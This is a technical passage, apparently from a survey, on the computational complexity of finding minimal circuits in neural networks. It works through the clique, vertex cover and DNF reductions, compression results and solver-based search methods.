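- Two neurons have the same b and the same c, so one neuron can replace both by using the sum of their outgoing weights.
- Two neurons have opposite b and opposite c. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one neuron can replace both by using the difference of their outgoing weights.

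For example, the network 3 tanh(2x + 1) + 2 tanh(−2x − 1) + 5 tanh(1) has three hidden neurons. The first two combine into tanh(2x + 1), and the third contributes a constant of about 3.81, so one neuron is enough. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that always finds the smallest network in this way. It spends most of its running time sorting the neurons by their incoming weights and biases to find those that can merge, so it takes on the order of h log h steps for h neurons.

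Finding the smallest circuit in the same kind of network is much harder. Suppose every hidden neuron computes tanh(x) and the outgoing weights are 7, −3, −4 and 5. They add up to 5, so the network computes 5 tanh(x), and one neuron with weight 5 can replace all four. A circuit cannot change the weights. Under zero ablation it computes the same function only if the weights of the removed neurons add up to zero, as 7, −3 and −4 do. Looking for such a set among many numbers is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. Adding up the weights gives the smallest network immediately, while even deciding whether anyone can remove any neurons at all is NP-complete. (This hardness depends on weights with many digits. For small whole numbers, a standard method finds the answer quickly.)

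Weights in a trained network will almost never match or cancel exactly. Farrugia-Roberts notes that compressible networks make up a vanishing share of all possible networks, though training does not pick networks at random and may favor compressible ones. He therefore asks how few neurons are enough if every weight and bias may change by at most ε. Deciding whether a given number is enough is NP-complete. A simple greedy method takes on the order of h² steps but gives only an upper bound. Grouping the neurons is the hard part, because a neuron may be close enough to merge with either of two others that are too far apart to merge with each other.

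*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to shrink a deep ReLU network without changing its function, by removing neurons, merging them and folding whole layers together. It distinguishes agreement on every input from agreement on the inputs that can occur in an application. Requiring only the second makes compression easier, because some neurons are always off or always on for those inputs. The ones that are always off do nothing. If a neuron is always on, it just passes on its weighted sum, so the next layer may be able to get the same information from other neurons.

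The follow-up, *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021), finds all such neurons by solving one optimization problem with continuous and whole-number variables. It then compresses each layer all at once, whereas the older method handled each neuron separately. But neither removing idle neurons nor merging obvious duplicates is guaranteed to give the smallest network. Farrugia-Roberts points out that the 2020 method misses some opportunities to remove neurons.

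*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Lee, October 2026) proves that a related problem is NP-hard. Given a ReLU network, the problem is to find the fewest hidden neurons with which a two-hidden-layer network can approximate it. The error is a kind of average over all inputs, so the two networks don't have to agree exactly anywhere. The proof turns a logical formula into a target network. If no assignment makes the formula true, zero hidden neurons are enough. Otherwise, the approximation needs at least d + 2, where d is the number of input variables. The problem is NP-hard even with one input variable and one output.

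Lee presents the result as a justification for approximate methods, but the gap between 0 and d + 2 also rules out some of those. An algorithm guaranteed to use at most ten times the smallest number of neurons would have to use none when none are needed, so it would also solve the original logic problem.

### Small formulas and small logic circuits

Computer scientists studied similar questions about logic long before anyone looked for circuits in neural networks. The two subjects are connected because neurons can act as logic gates. For binary inputs, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is AND and relu(1 − x) is NOT, so any logical formula can be converted quickly into a deep network. If no input makes the formula true, the smallest equivalent network always outputs 0. A fast method for finding the smallest equivalent deep network would therefore decide whether a formula can be true, which is an NP-complete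 problem.

Formula minimization is the problem of deciding whether there is a formula of at most a given size that matches a given formula on every assignment. David Buchfuhrer and Christopher Umans proved that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete under reductions that may call a solver several times.

In the similar Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP), the function is given as a complete truth table, and the question is whether a logic circuit with at most s gates computes it. (A logic circuit is a design built from AND, OR and NOT gates, not a subgraph of a larger network.) MCSP is in NP because one can check a proposed circuit against every row in time polynomial in the size of the table. But the table for a formula or neural network with 60 binary inputs would have about 10¹⁸ rows, too many to write out, so formula minimization is the closer comparison for trained networks.

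Nobody knows whether MCSP is NP-complete. *XOR-SE in PTIME* (Jackman, March 2026) described this as a major question that had been open for at least 75 years. The question does not appear among the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of manuscripts that an unreleased OpenAI model produced.

MCSP is probably not in P. *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size*, by Allender, Ilango and Vafa, explains that a fast algorithm for MCSP would mean there are no secure one-way functions, the easy-to-compute but hard-to-reverse functions that cryptography depends on. However, proving MCSP NP-hard by an ordinary reduction would also prove that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast, error-free randomized algorithm. Almost everyone expects that to be true, but Allender, Ilango and Vafa knew of no techniques that could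 prove it.

Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, gave what he considers the strongest evidence that the problem is NP-complete. His proof assumes that algorithms and circuits can consult a shared random function. Mazor and Pass (2024), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, showed under cryptographic assumptions that some approximate versions are not NP-complete if the reductions must also translate solutions. The two results are compatible because finding the exact minimum size may be harder than telling functions that have small circuits from functions that need much larger ones.

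Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, in *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, tried to extend a 2020 proof that MCSP is hard when the truth table has blanks. That proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the claim that deciding whether a formula can be true takes time exponential in its number of variables. OpenAI's models proved the hypothesis false in October 2026, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The 2020 proof therefore no longer shows that the problem is hard, but a separate proof that it is NP-hard does not use the hypothesis.

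Hardness results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial. The Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 3, 2026) described P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

### What counts as one part

Even with the network, test and grade fixed, the smallest circuit depends on what counts as one part. Hadad and colleagues used the 31 neurons of a small network for handwritten digits. For three image networks, with 8, 48 and 72 convolutional filters, they used the filters, each of which detects one pattern across the whole image. They chose these parts as a compromise between an easy search and circuits that people can interpret. In the smallest of the three image networks, the circuits that provably matched the network throughout a region had on average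 6.8 of the eight filters.

Counting connections instead of neurons can change which circuit is smallest. Take a network with ten binary inputs:

- p = relu(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9)
- q₁ = x₁
- q₂ = x₂
- output = step(2p + q₁ + q₂ − 1.5)

When all ten inputs are 1, so are p, q₁ and q₂, and the output is 1. Under zero ablation, the smallest circuit for this input by number of neurons is {p}, which gives a sum of 0.5. But this circuit needs 11 connections: p's outgoing connection and all ten incoming ones, since removing any one of those drops p to 0. The circuit {q₁, q₂} gives the same sum with two neurons and only four connections. The smallest circuit for this input therefore depends on whether we count neurons or connections, and the two circuits share no hidden neurons.

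Counting coarse parts can hide a lot of detail. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, but it counts as one part even if the circuit needs only one of those neurons. If a set of blocks is sufficient, then all the neurons inside them are sufficient too, so the total number of neurons in those blocks is an upper bound on the number needed. A small circuit of neurons can still involve many blocks, since 12 neurons could include one from each of the model's 12 MLP blocks.

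Researchers also use learned features as the parts of a circuit. These are patterns of activity across many neurons, often found by training a second model on the network's activations. They can give smaller circuits when a network spreads information over several neurons. Suppose a network has binary inputs u and v, hidden neurons h₁ = relu(u + v) and h₂ = relu(u − v + 1), and output step(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5). Since h₁ + h₂ = 2u + 1, the network outputs u. Under zero ablation it needs both neurons, because each one mixes u with v. But if the features are h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂, the output depends only on the first, so the smallest circuit has one part.

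Every network has a trivially small circuit if features can be chosen freely enough. One could define the entire weighted sum that enters the output neuron as a single feature, and the circuit would then have at most one part. This circuit would explain nothing, because all the computation would be inside the feature. A count of learned features is therefore informative only if something limits how complicated each feature can be, or if people can understand the features independently of the circuit.

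## How hard it is to find the smallest circuit for one input

Agreement on a single input is the easiest kind to check, but finding the smallest circuit that achieves it is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues state the decision problem roughly as follows:

Given a multilayer perceptron M, an input x and a number u, is there a circuit C of at most u neurons with C(x) = M(x)?

The limit u includes the input and output neurons, and every neuron outside the circuit has the value 0.

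Anyone can check a proposed circuit by counting its neurons, running it and the network once each on x, and comparing the outputs. This takes about one multiplication per connection, so the problem is in NP. It is also in NP for a finite list of inputs, since the check only needs more runs.

### From cliques to circuits

To show that the problem is NP-hard, Adolfi and colleagues translate the clique problem into it. A clique is a set of vertices in a graph that all have edges to one another, like the party guests who all know each other. Given a graph and a number k, the translation builds a network with four layers:

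- one input neuron, whose value is 1
- one neuron per vertex, which copies the input
- one neuron per edge, which adds up the neurons of its two endpoints and has a bias of −1
- one output neuron, which adds up the edge neurons and has a bias of −(k(k − 1)/2 − 1)

An edge neuron computes relu(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 if the circuit keeps both endpoints of the edge, and relu(1 − 1) = 0 if it keeps only one. A clique of k vertices has k(k − 1)/2 edges, and the output is 1 only if at least that many edge neurons are on. The size limit is u = k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2, which is enough for the vertices and edges of one clique plus the input and output neurons.

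Take the graph with vertices 1 to 4 and edges 12, 13, 23 and 34, and let k = 3. The network has 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 neurons, the output bias is −2 and the size limit is 8. In the full network all four edge neurons are on, so the final sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the output is 1. A circuit needs at least three active edge neurons to match this:

| Edge neurons kept | Vertex neurons they need | Neurons in the circuit |
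|---|---|---|
| 12, 13, 23 | 1, 2, 3 | 8 |
| 12, 13, 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| 12, 23, 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| 13, 23, 34 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| all four | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 |

Only the first circuit is small enough, and it exists because {1, 2, 3} is a triangle. Without edge 12, the graph has no triangle. Removing any of the nine neurons in its network changes the output, so there is no eight-neuron circuit.

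The argument works for every k. A circuit that outputs 1 has at least k(k − 1)/2 active edge neurons. Fewer than k vertices don't have that many pairs, so the circuit also has at least k vertex neurons. The size limit allows no more than this, so there are exactly k vertices and every pair of them has an edge. (If the whole graph has fewer than k(k − 1)/2 edges, the network outputs 0, and a circuit with no hidden neurons matches it. The published proof overlooks this case, but such a graph obviously has no clique of size k, so the translation can check for it first.)

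The translation is fast to compute. A party of 200 guests, with 5,000 pairs who know each other, becomes a network of 5,202 neurons. The question of whether there are 20 guests who all know one another becomes the question of whether 212 neurons are enough for a circuit.

The result holds even though the test of agreement is monotone. All the connections between neurons have weights of 0 or 1, so adding neurons never lowers the final sum. In the four-vertex example, a search that starts by removing edge neuron 12 gets stuck at a subset-minimal circuit of nine neurons, one more than the smallest circuit has. The result also does not depend on zero ablation. If the missing values come from a run on the input 0 instead, the circuits behave exactly as before, because every hidden neuron is 0 in that run.

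### Shallow networks and small circuits

The search is NP-hard even for networks with only two hidden layers, because every network in the clique translation has that depth.

The smallest circuit for one input is easy to find when the network has one hidden layer and one output neuron, because each hidden neuron adds a fixed amount to the final sum regardless of what else the circuit contains. If the network outputs 1, we can add neurons to the circuit in order of these amounts, largest first, until the sum is positive. If it outputs 0, we start with the most negative instead. This method fails in the clique network because an edge neuron contributes nothing unless the circuit also keeps both of its endpoints.

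Small circuits are easier to find by exhaustive search, but the work grows quickly with the circuit's size. Trying every set of five attention heads in GPT-2 small means testing about 481 million circuits, which is a lot of work but possible. For 26 heads, the size of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, there are about 3 × 10²⁸ sets. In general, trying every set of k parts out of n takes on the order of nᵏ steps, which is polynomial in n for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k.

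Parameterized complexity studies when an algorithm can avoid this growth. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in f(k) · nᶜ steps, where c is a constant and f can be any computable function. The number of steps may grow very fast with k, but for a fixed k it grows only polynomially with n.

The vertex cover problem has such an algorithm. The task is to find k vertices that together touch every edge of a graph. The algorithm picks any uncovered edge. One of its two endpoints must be in the cover, so the algorithm tries each in turn, and repeats until it has chosen k vertices. For k = 10, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of choices, even in a graph with 1,000 vertices, where an exhaustive search would check about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten.

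Clique is complete for a class called W[1], and the standard conjecture is that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable. The translation carries this hardness over to circuits. In the clique network, the depth, the number of inputs, the number of outputs and the largest weight are all fixed, while the output bias and the requested circuit size depend only on k. An algorithm whose running time grew faster than polynomially only in these quantities would therefore solve clique in f(k) · nᶜ steps. So if the conjecture holds, the search can be hard even when all these quantities are small.

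This result relies on a stronger assumption than the NP-hardness result for shallow networks, which needs only P ≠ NP. The conjecture about W[1] implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has shown the reverse.

A small total number of neurons does help. With n neurons there are at most 2ⁿ circuits, and each takes one run to test. The 31-neuron digit network that Hadad and colleagues used has about two billion circuits, which a computer can test on one input. Their largest image network, with 72 filters, has about 5 × 10²¹, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 150,000 years. If a network's depth and width are both small, its total number of neurons is also small, so the search is feasible. The clique network is shallow, but its hidden layers can be very wide.

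Testing every possible circuit can be impractical even in toy experiments. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trains tiny networks with two inputs and two hidden layers to compute logic gates, then searches them for circuits that compute each gate perfectly. There are too many candidates to test them all, so the search covers only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network, and the resulting counts are lower bounds.

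### Settling for nearly the smallest

A researcher may not mind if a circuit has 103 neurons when 100 would do. Some NP-hard problems have a polynomial-time approximation scheme, meaning that for any tolerance, such as 10% or 1%, some polynomial-time algorithm gets that close to the best solution. The algorithms may become much slower as the tolerance shrinks. Adolfi and colleagues use vertex cover to show that finding the smallest circuit has no such scheme unless P = NP.

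The network has an input neuron with the value 1, three hidden layers and an output neuron. The first hidden layer has a NOT neuron for each vertex. The second has an AND neuron for each edge, connected to the neurons for the edge's two endpoints. The third has a NOT neuron for each edge, and the output neuron is an AND over this layer. The intended circuit keeps both neurons for every edge and the neuron for at least one of the edge's endpoints. The smallest circuit of this kind has 2|E| + k + 2 neurons, where |E| is the number of edges and k is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

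This proof requires every neuron in a circuit to have a path of non-zero connections back to the input. Adolfi and colleagues describe circuits as connected from end to end, but their formal definition doesn't include this requirement. Without it the proof fails, because a NOT neuron with no inputs outputs relu(1) = 1, so the last hidden layer would be enough by itself for any graph.

A simpler network avoids the problem. It keeps the input neuron, and each vertex neuron copies the input. Each edge has its own output neuron, which computes step(v + w) from the edge's endpoints v and w. The network outputs 1 for every edge, and a circuit gives the same outputs if and only if it keeps at least one endpoint of each edge. For the four-vertex graph, the smallest vertex covers are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, so the smallest circuits have one input neuron, two vertex neurons and four output neurons. This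 also shows that finding the smallest circuit in a network with one hidden layer is easy only when there are few outputs.

Suppose every vertex has at most three edges. If the smallest cover has k vertices, the graph has at most 3k edges, so the smallest circuit has at most 1 + k + 3k ≤ 5k neurons. A circuit within 1% of the smallest then has at most 0.05k extra neurons. Every circuit contains all the input and output neurons, so the extra neurons are all vertex neurons, and the cover is within 5% of the smallest. An approximation scheme for circuits would therefore give one for vertex cover on these graphs, which cannot exist unless P = NP.

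Adolfi and colleagues also rule out additive approximation, where the circuit may have up to a fixed number c more neurons than the smallest one. This can be shown by replacing each vertex neuron in the simple network with a chain of c + 1 neurons, each copying the one before. A chain with any neuron missing outputs 0, so including one more vertex adds c + 1 neurons. A circuit with at most c extra neurons must therefore use the fewest possible vertices, and finding it would solve vertex cover exactly.

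Longer chains also rule out much cruder guarantees. The hitting set problem is to choose as few people as possible so that every committee has at least one of them as a member. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within any fixed multiple of the smallest. To turn this into a circuit problem, each person becomes a chain and each committee becomes an output neuron. If the chains are long enough to dominate the circuit's size, a polynomial-time algorithm that always found a circuit at most 100 times as large as the smallest would give a similar guarantee for hitting set, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

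That leaves algorithms that involve some chance of failure. Adolfi and colleagues consider three types:

- always fast, and wrong on only a few of the possible problems of each size
- always fast, and right with high probability on each problem
- always right, and fast with high probability

They argue that widely believed conjectures about complexity classes rule out all three. However, the first type allows very few errors, so a method that works on only 99% of the networks people actually train is compatible with all of these results.

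### Counting small circuits

If small circuits are common, a simple search may find one by chance. Adolfi and colleagues therefore ask how hard it is to count the circuits of at most u neurons that match the network on x.

In the clique translation, every clique of size k corresponds to exactly one circuit within the size limit. The four-vertex graph has one triangle, so one circuit of eight neurons passes, out of 28 that contain the input and output neurons. If all six possible edges are present, there are four triangles and four such circuits. Counting circuits is therefore at least as hard as counting cliques, which is complete for #P (read "sharp P"), the class of problems that count the solutions to an NP problem. #P problems seem to be much harder than NP problems, since a fast algorithm for them would also make every Σ₂ᵖ problem easy. Keeping the depth, weights and circuit size small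 does not appear to make counting easier either, for the same reasons as before.

Some #P-complete counts are hard to compute exactly but easy to estimate by random sampling. Here, sampling gives a good estimate of the share of circuits that work on x, but not always of their number. A researcher can draw 10,000 random circuits of a given size, run each on x, and learn the share that passes to within about one percentage point. If the share is 20%, random sampling is enough to find a circuit of that size. But if none of the 10,000 passes, the true number could be zero or many billions. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two would have to distinguish zero from one, so computing it would also solve the original NP-complete problem.

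When many circuits of the same size reproduce the output, they are easier to find, but Adolfi and colleagues point out that each is a competing explanation of how the network produced that output.

### Handing the search to a solver

Because the problem is NP-complete, it can be translated into any other NP-complete problem, including ones with good software, such as satisfiability (SAT) and integer programming. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Integer programming optimizes a sum subject to linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. The version that covers every possible input cannot be translated this way unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ.

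For integer programming, the difficulty is to express relu with linear constraints. Let p be the weighted sum entering a neuron, including its bias, and let h be the neuron's value. Let L ≤ 0 and U ≥ 0 be numbers that p can never go below or above. Two variables, each 0 or 1, act as switches: s is 1 if the circuit keeps the neuron, and z is 1 if the neuron is active. The constraints are:

- h ≥ 0
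- h ≥ p − U(1 − s)
- h ≤ p − L(1 − z)
- h ≤ Uz
- h ≤ Us

If s = 0, the first and last constraints force h to be 0, as zero ablation requires. If s = 1 and z = 1, the second and third constraints give h = p. If s = 1 and z = 0, then h = 0, which the second constraint allows only when p ≤ 0. Another constraint requires the right output, and the solver minimizes the sum of the s variables. If the solver finishes, its result is guaranteed to be a minimum circuit.

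A SAT formula can't add numbers directly, so limiting the circuit to u of the network's n neurons requires a counter. The counter can be built from true-or-false variables r(j, p), each meaning that the circuit keeps at least p of the first j neurons. This is true if the circuit keeps at least p of the first j − 1 neurons, or if it keeps at least p − 1 of them and also neuron j. The formula enforces the limit by requiring r(n, u + 1) to be false. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses the same kind of counter to encode the neurons themselves. This works because when a neuron's inputs and weights are all 1 or −1, its output depends only on how many inputs match their weights.

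ElAraby, Wolf and Carvalho (2020), in *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming*, applied a similar integer program to trained image networks. They replaced the switch s with a score between 0 and 1, where a lower score shrinks the neuron's activity. The solver balanced low scores against correct answers on a small batch of images, typically one per class. They then removed neurons with scores below a threshold. In a digit classifier with 400 hidden neurons, this removed 44.5% of the neurons and reduced accuracy from 98.1% to 95.9%. Removing the same number from each layer at random reduced accuracy to 83.6%. The scores therefore carry information about which neurons matter, but because they are rounded with a threshold, the resulting circuit is not guaranteed to be the smallest. For their largest network, ElAraby and colleagues also had to compute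 the scores one layer at a time.

Another way to keep the problem manageable is to encode only part of the network. *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* (2020) looks for the fewest input pixels that explain a decision. A gradient-based method first picks out the important neurons in the first layer, and a solver then finds the smallest set of pixels that keeps those neurons above a fixed fraction of their original activity. The encoding leaves out the later layers, so these pixels are not necessarily the smallest set that explains the decision.

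Language models are harder to encode, because attention multiplies activations together and applies exponentials, which linear constraints cannot express exactly. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) avoided this by leaving the model's computation out of the program. They gave every edge a score estimating its effect on a task, then had a solver pick the connected set of at most k edges with the highest total score. They compared this with the usual greedy method, which builds the circuit backwards from the output.

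The solver was much better at maximizing the total score, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. On name completion in GPT-2 small, a measure of the distance between circuit and model fell only from 0.0308 to 0.0294, even with an extra rule favoring edges with positive scores. On the same task in Gemma-2, a larger model, it rose from 0.0658 to 0.0760. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in the scores, and add that the solver works poorly with large numbers of edges. Adding up separate scores also leaves out how edges depend on one another, which is what makes the clique network hard.

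Hadad and colleagues came closer to an exact search on small image networks, with a test that covers a region around an input. They look for blocking sets, sets of parts whose removal makes the whole network fail the test. If the test is monotone, every passing circuit contains at least one part from each blocking set. A solver can then find the smallest collection of parts that includes at least one from every blocking set found so far. No passing circuit can be smaller than this collection, so if the collection passes, it is a minimum circuit.

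In the four-vertex clique network, for example, removing vertex neuron 1, 2 or 3 breaks the network, so every circuit needs all three. Removing any two edge neurons also breaks it, so every circuit needs at least three edge neurons, and therefore at least six hidden neurons in total. Removing vertex neuron 4 together with edge neuron 12, 13 or 23 breaks it too, so the only possible circuit with six hidden neurons is the triangle on vertices 1, 2 and 3.

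Hadad and colleagues tried sets of up to three parts. 72 filters give 62,268 such sets, far fewer than the 5 × 10²¹ possible circuits. Some of the collections passed the test, so they are minimum circuits if the test is monotone. In some runs, the ordinary greedy search had already found a circuit as small as the lower bound. For a single input, each set would need only one run of the network. However, agreement under zero ablation is often not monotone, and then a circuit smaller than the supposed lower bound may exist.

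## How hard it is to find the smallest circuit for every input

When a circuit has to agree with its network on one input, a single run of each is enough to check it. When it has to agree on every input, the problem takes a different form, which Adolfi and colleagues write as

∃C ∀x: C(x) = M(x)

The problem is to decide whether some circuit C of at most k neurons gives the same output as M on every input. The inputs are binary, and the other rules are the same as in the problem for one input. The searcher has to choose a circuit and also check that no input makes its output differ from M's. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

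There can be too many inputs to test even a single circuit on all of them. Hadad and colleagues used a digit network small enough for a computer to test every circuit in it on one image, but the computer couldn't test even one of those circuits on all 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels.

### Checking a single circuit

For any logical formula, we can build a network of AND and NOT neurons whose last hidden neuron, t, is 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise, and whose output is step(t). Deleting t leaves a circuit that always outputs 0, so the circuit matches the network on every input exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. A fast method for checking whether t can be deleted would therefore decide whether a formula can be true, which is an NP-complete problem. Checking whether a circuit matches the network on every input is thus coNP-complete.

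*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves a similar result about removing inputs, such as sensors, from a decision-making system. If a compact logic circuit computes the scores behind the decisions, it is coNP-complete to check whether the remaining inputs always determine the right decision after one is removed.

Choosing which inputs to keep adds no further difficulty if every combination of input values can occur. An input then has to stay if changing it alone can ever change the decision, and Simas shows that these inputs together are always enough to determine the decision, so there is only one smallest set. There can be several smallest sets if some combinations never occur. For example, if two sensors always read (0, 0) or (1, 1), and these readings call for different decisions, either sensor alone is enough. Simas proves that choosing a set within a size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete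 when combinations can be missing. Circuits involve this kind of choice even if every combination of input values can occur, because two parts of a network can do the same job.

### Choosing the terms of a formula

The Σ₂ᵖ-completeness proof starts from a problem about formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula joins terms by OR, and each term joins literals (variables or their negations) by AND, so the formula is true if at least one term is. The input is a number k and a DNF formula that is true under every assignment and has at most three literals per term. The problem is to decide whether some k of the terms are enough to keep the formula always true. This is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, since it involves choosing terms and then checking that no assignment makes all the chosen terms false.

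A small example is the formula x ∨ y ∨ (¬x ∧ ¬y) ∨ ¬x, where ∨ means OR, ∧ means AND and ¬ means NOT:

| x, y | x | y | ¬x ∧ ¬y | ¬x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row contains a 1, so the formula is always true. Only the term x covers the row (1, 0), so the formula must keep it. The term ¬x covers every row that x does not, so these two terms are enough. Without ¬x, the formula needs all three of the other terms.

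Adolfi and colleagues turn a formula with |V| variables and T terms into a network with these neurons:

- an input neuron for each variable
- two variable neurons for each variable, one that copies it and one that computes its negation
- a term neuron for each term, which is 1 if all the term's literals are 1
- one gadget neuron, which adds up all the variable neurons and has a bias of −(|V| − 1)
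- a gated neuron for each term, which computes relu(term + gadget − 1)
- an output neuron, which outputs 1 if any gated neuron is on

This makes 3|V| + 2T + 2 neurons, or 16 in the example.

The gadget forces every circuit to keep all the variable neurons. On any input, exactly one of each variable's two neurons is 1, so the variable neurons add up to |V| and the gadget is |V| − (|V| − 1) = 1. If a circuit leaves out a variable neuron, then on some inputs the sum is only |V| − 1 and the gadget is 0. That turns off all the gated neurons, so the circuit outputs 0 where the network outputs 1. Without the gadget, a circuit could drop variables and include extra terms in their place.

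A term contributes to the output only if the circuit keeps both its term neuron and its gated neuron. A circuit with k terms therefore has 3|V| neurons for the inputs and variables, 2k for the terms, and two for the gadget and the output. The size limit is this total, 3|V| + 2k + 2, and a circuit within it exists exactly when k terms keep the formula always true. In the example, the limit for k = 2 is 12, and the circuit with the terms x and ¬x meets it. For k = 1, the limit is 10, and no circuit meets it.

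(Adolfi and colleagues print the gadget's bias without its minus sign, and the proof fails with that value. In the example the bias would be 1 instead of −1. A circuit could then consist of the two inputs, the neurons for x and ¬x, the gadget, one gated neuron and the output. The gadget would always be 1 + 1 = 2 and the gated neuron relu(0 + 2 − 1) = 1, so these seven neurons would match the network without containing a single complete term.)

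The test of agreement is monotone here because all weights after the first hidden layer are 0 or 1 and every circuit keeps the inputs. Even so, a search that removes the term ¬x first gets stuck at a subset-minimal circuit of 14 neurons.

All of these hard networks output 1 for every input, because the formulas are always true. A single output neuron with a bias of 1 does the same, so the smallest equivalent network is trivial to find. This doesn't help find the smallest circuit, though, because the output neuron in M has no such bias and needs at least one hidden neuron to turn it on. The only hard part is choosing parts of M and certifying that they are enough.

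The proof depends on the step function in the output neuron. Without it, the output would be the number of true terms, and a circuit could match that only by keeping every term. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that circuit problems in general are hard because of yes-or-no outputs, since many of their other proofs don't need them. They leave to future work whether the search becomes easier if the circuit's output may differ slightly from the network's.

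### Two solvers taking turns

Two programs can find the smallest circuit that works on every input by taking turns. One finds the smallest circuit that works on a short list of inputs, and the other looks for an input where that circuit fails and adds it to the list. They alternate because a program for NP-complete problems can't solve the whole problem in a single run unless NP = Σ₂ᵖ.

Suppose the list for the example formula starts with (1, 0). The smallest circuit that works on that input keeps only the term x, and it fails on (0, 0). With both inputs on the list, the first program may choose the terms x and ¬x ∧ ¬y, which fail on (0, 1). With all three inputs on the list, the only pair that works is x and ¬x. The second program finds no input where this pair fails, so the search ends.

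The final circuit is a minimum global circuit, because any global circuit also has to work on the list and so can't be smaller than the smallest circuit for the list. This holds even if the test isn't monotone, and even an unfinished search gives a lower bound on the minimum size. However, each turn requires solving a hard problem, and the list may grow to exponential length before the search ends.

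### Networks with few inputs

The extra difficulty comes from having many inputs to check. The clique network from the previous section has a single input neuron, so there are only two inputs, 0 and 1. When the input is 0, every neuron is 0 in the network and in every circuit, so every circuit agrees with the network. A circuit that works on the input 1 therefore works on both, and finding the smallest global circuit in these networks is NP-complete.

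The same is true of the vertex cover and hitting set networks. The limits on approximation and the result that shallow networks and small circuits don't make the search easy therefore also apply to global circuits, without any new proof. Adolfi and colleagues prove the global approximation result with a much more complicated graph, because their vertex cover network behaves differently when its input is 0.

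### Other questions about circuits

Adolfi and colleagues made the same comparison for several other problems. In each row of this table, u is a limit on the number of neurons, and "open" marks the cases they could not fully settle in 2025.

| Problem | One input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient: find at most u neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
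| Subset-minimal: find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons with no removable set | NP-complete | open: NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Necessary: find at most u neurons that include one from every sufficient circuit | open: NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ | open: NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Ablated: find at most u neurons whose deletion changes the network's output | NP-complete | open: NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Clamped: find at most u neurons that change the output when held at a given value | NP-complete | open: NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
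| Patched: find at most u neurons that produce another input's output when they take their values from it | NP-complete | open: NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Robust: decide whether the output survives every deletion of up to u neurons from a given region | coNP-complete | open: coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |

(Π₂ᵖ contains the questions of the form "does every choice have some answer?", the mirror image of Σ₂ᵖ. For the ablated and clamped rows, "every input" means that the same neurons have to change the output on all inputs.)

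No later paper seems to have settled the open cells, but most of them have short answers.

A network fails to be robust if deleting some set of neurons changes its output on some input. Checking a given set and input takes two runs of the network, one with the set and one without, so the global problem is in coNP. It is also coNP-hard, and therefore coNP-complete.

The subset-minimal problem has the same yes-or-no answer as the sufficient one, because every sufficient circuit contains a subset-minimal circuit that is no larger. The global subset-minimal problem is therefore also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

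The proof takes more work for ablation. A standard Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem is to decide whether some setting of the variables a₁, …, aₙ makes a formula true for every setting of its other variables. The translation uses a network whose inputs are the other variables. For each aᵢ, the network has two hidden neurons, pᵢ and qᵢ, which are always 1 in the intact network. In the rest of the network, aᵢ counts as true if pᵢ is 0. The network outputs 1 only if the formula is true and every pair contains a 0, so the intact network always outputs 0.

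If n deletions are allowed, the only way to change the output on every input is to delete one neuron from each pair, which uses up all n. The resulting setting of a₁, …, aₙ has to make the formula true for every input. Deleting neurons elsewhere doesn't help if the network contains n + 1 separate copies of the checking part and outputs 1 only when all of them do, because at least one copy stays intact. Global ablation is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

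Clamping a neuron at 0 is the same as deleting it, so global clamping is Σ₂ᵖ-complete too. For patching, we add an input s that every pᵢ and qᵢ copies, make the network output 1 whenever s is 0, and take the replacement values from a run with s = 0. Patching pᵢ or qᵢ then sets it to 0, and the rest of the argument is the same.

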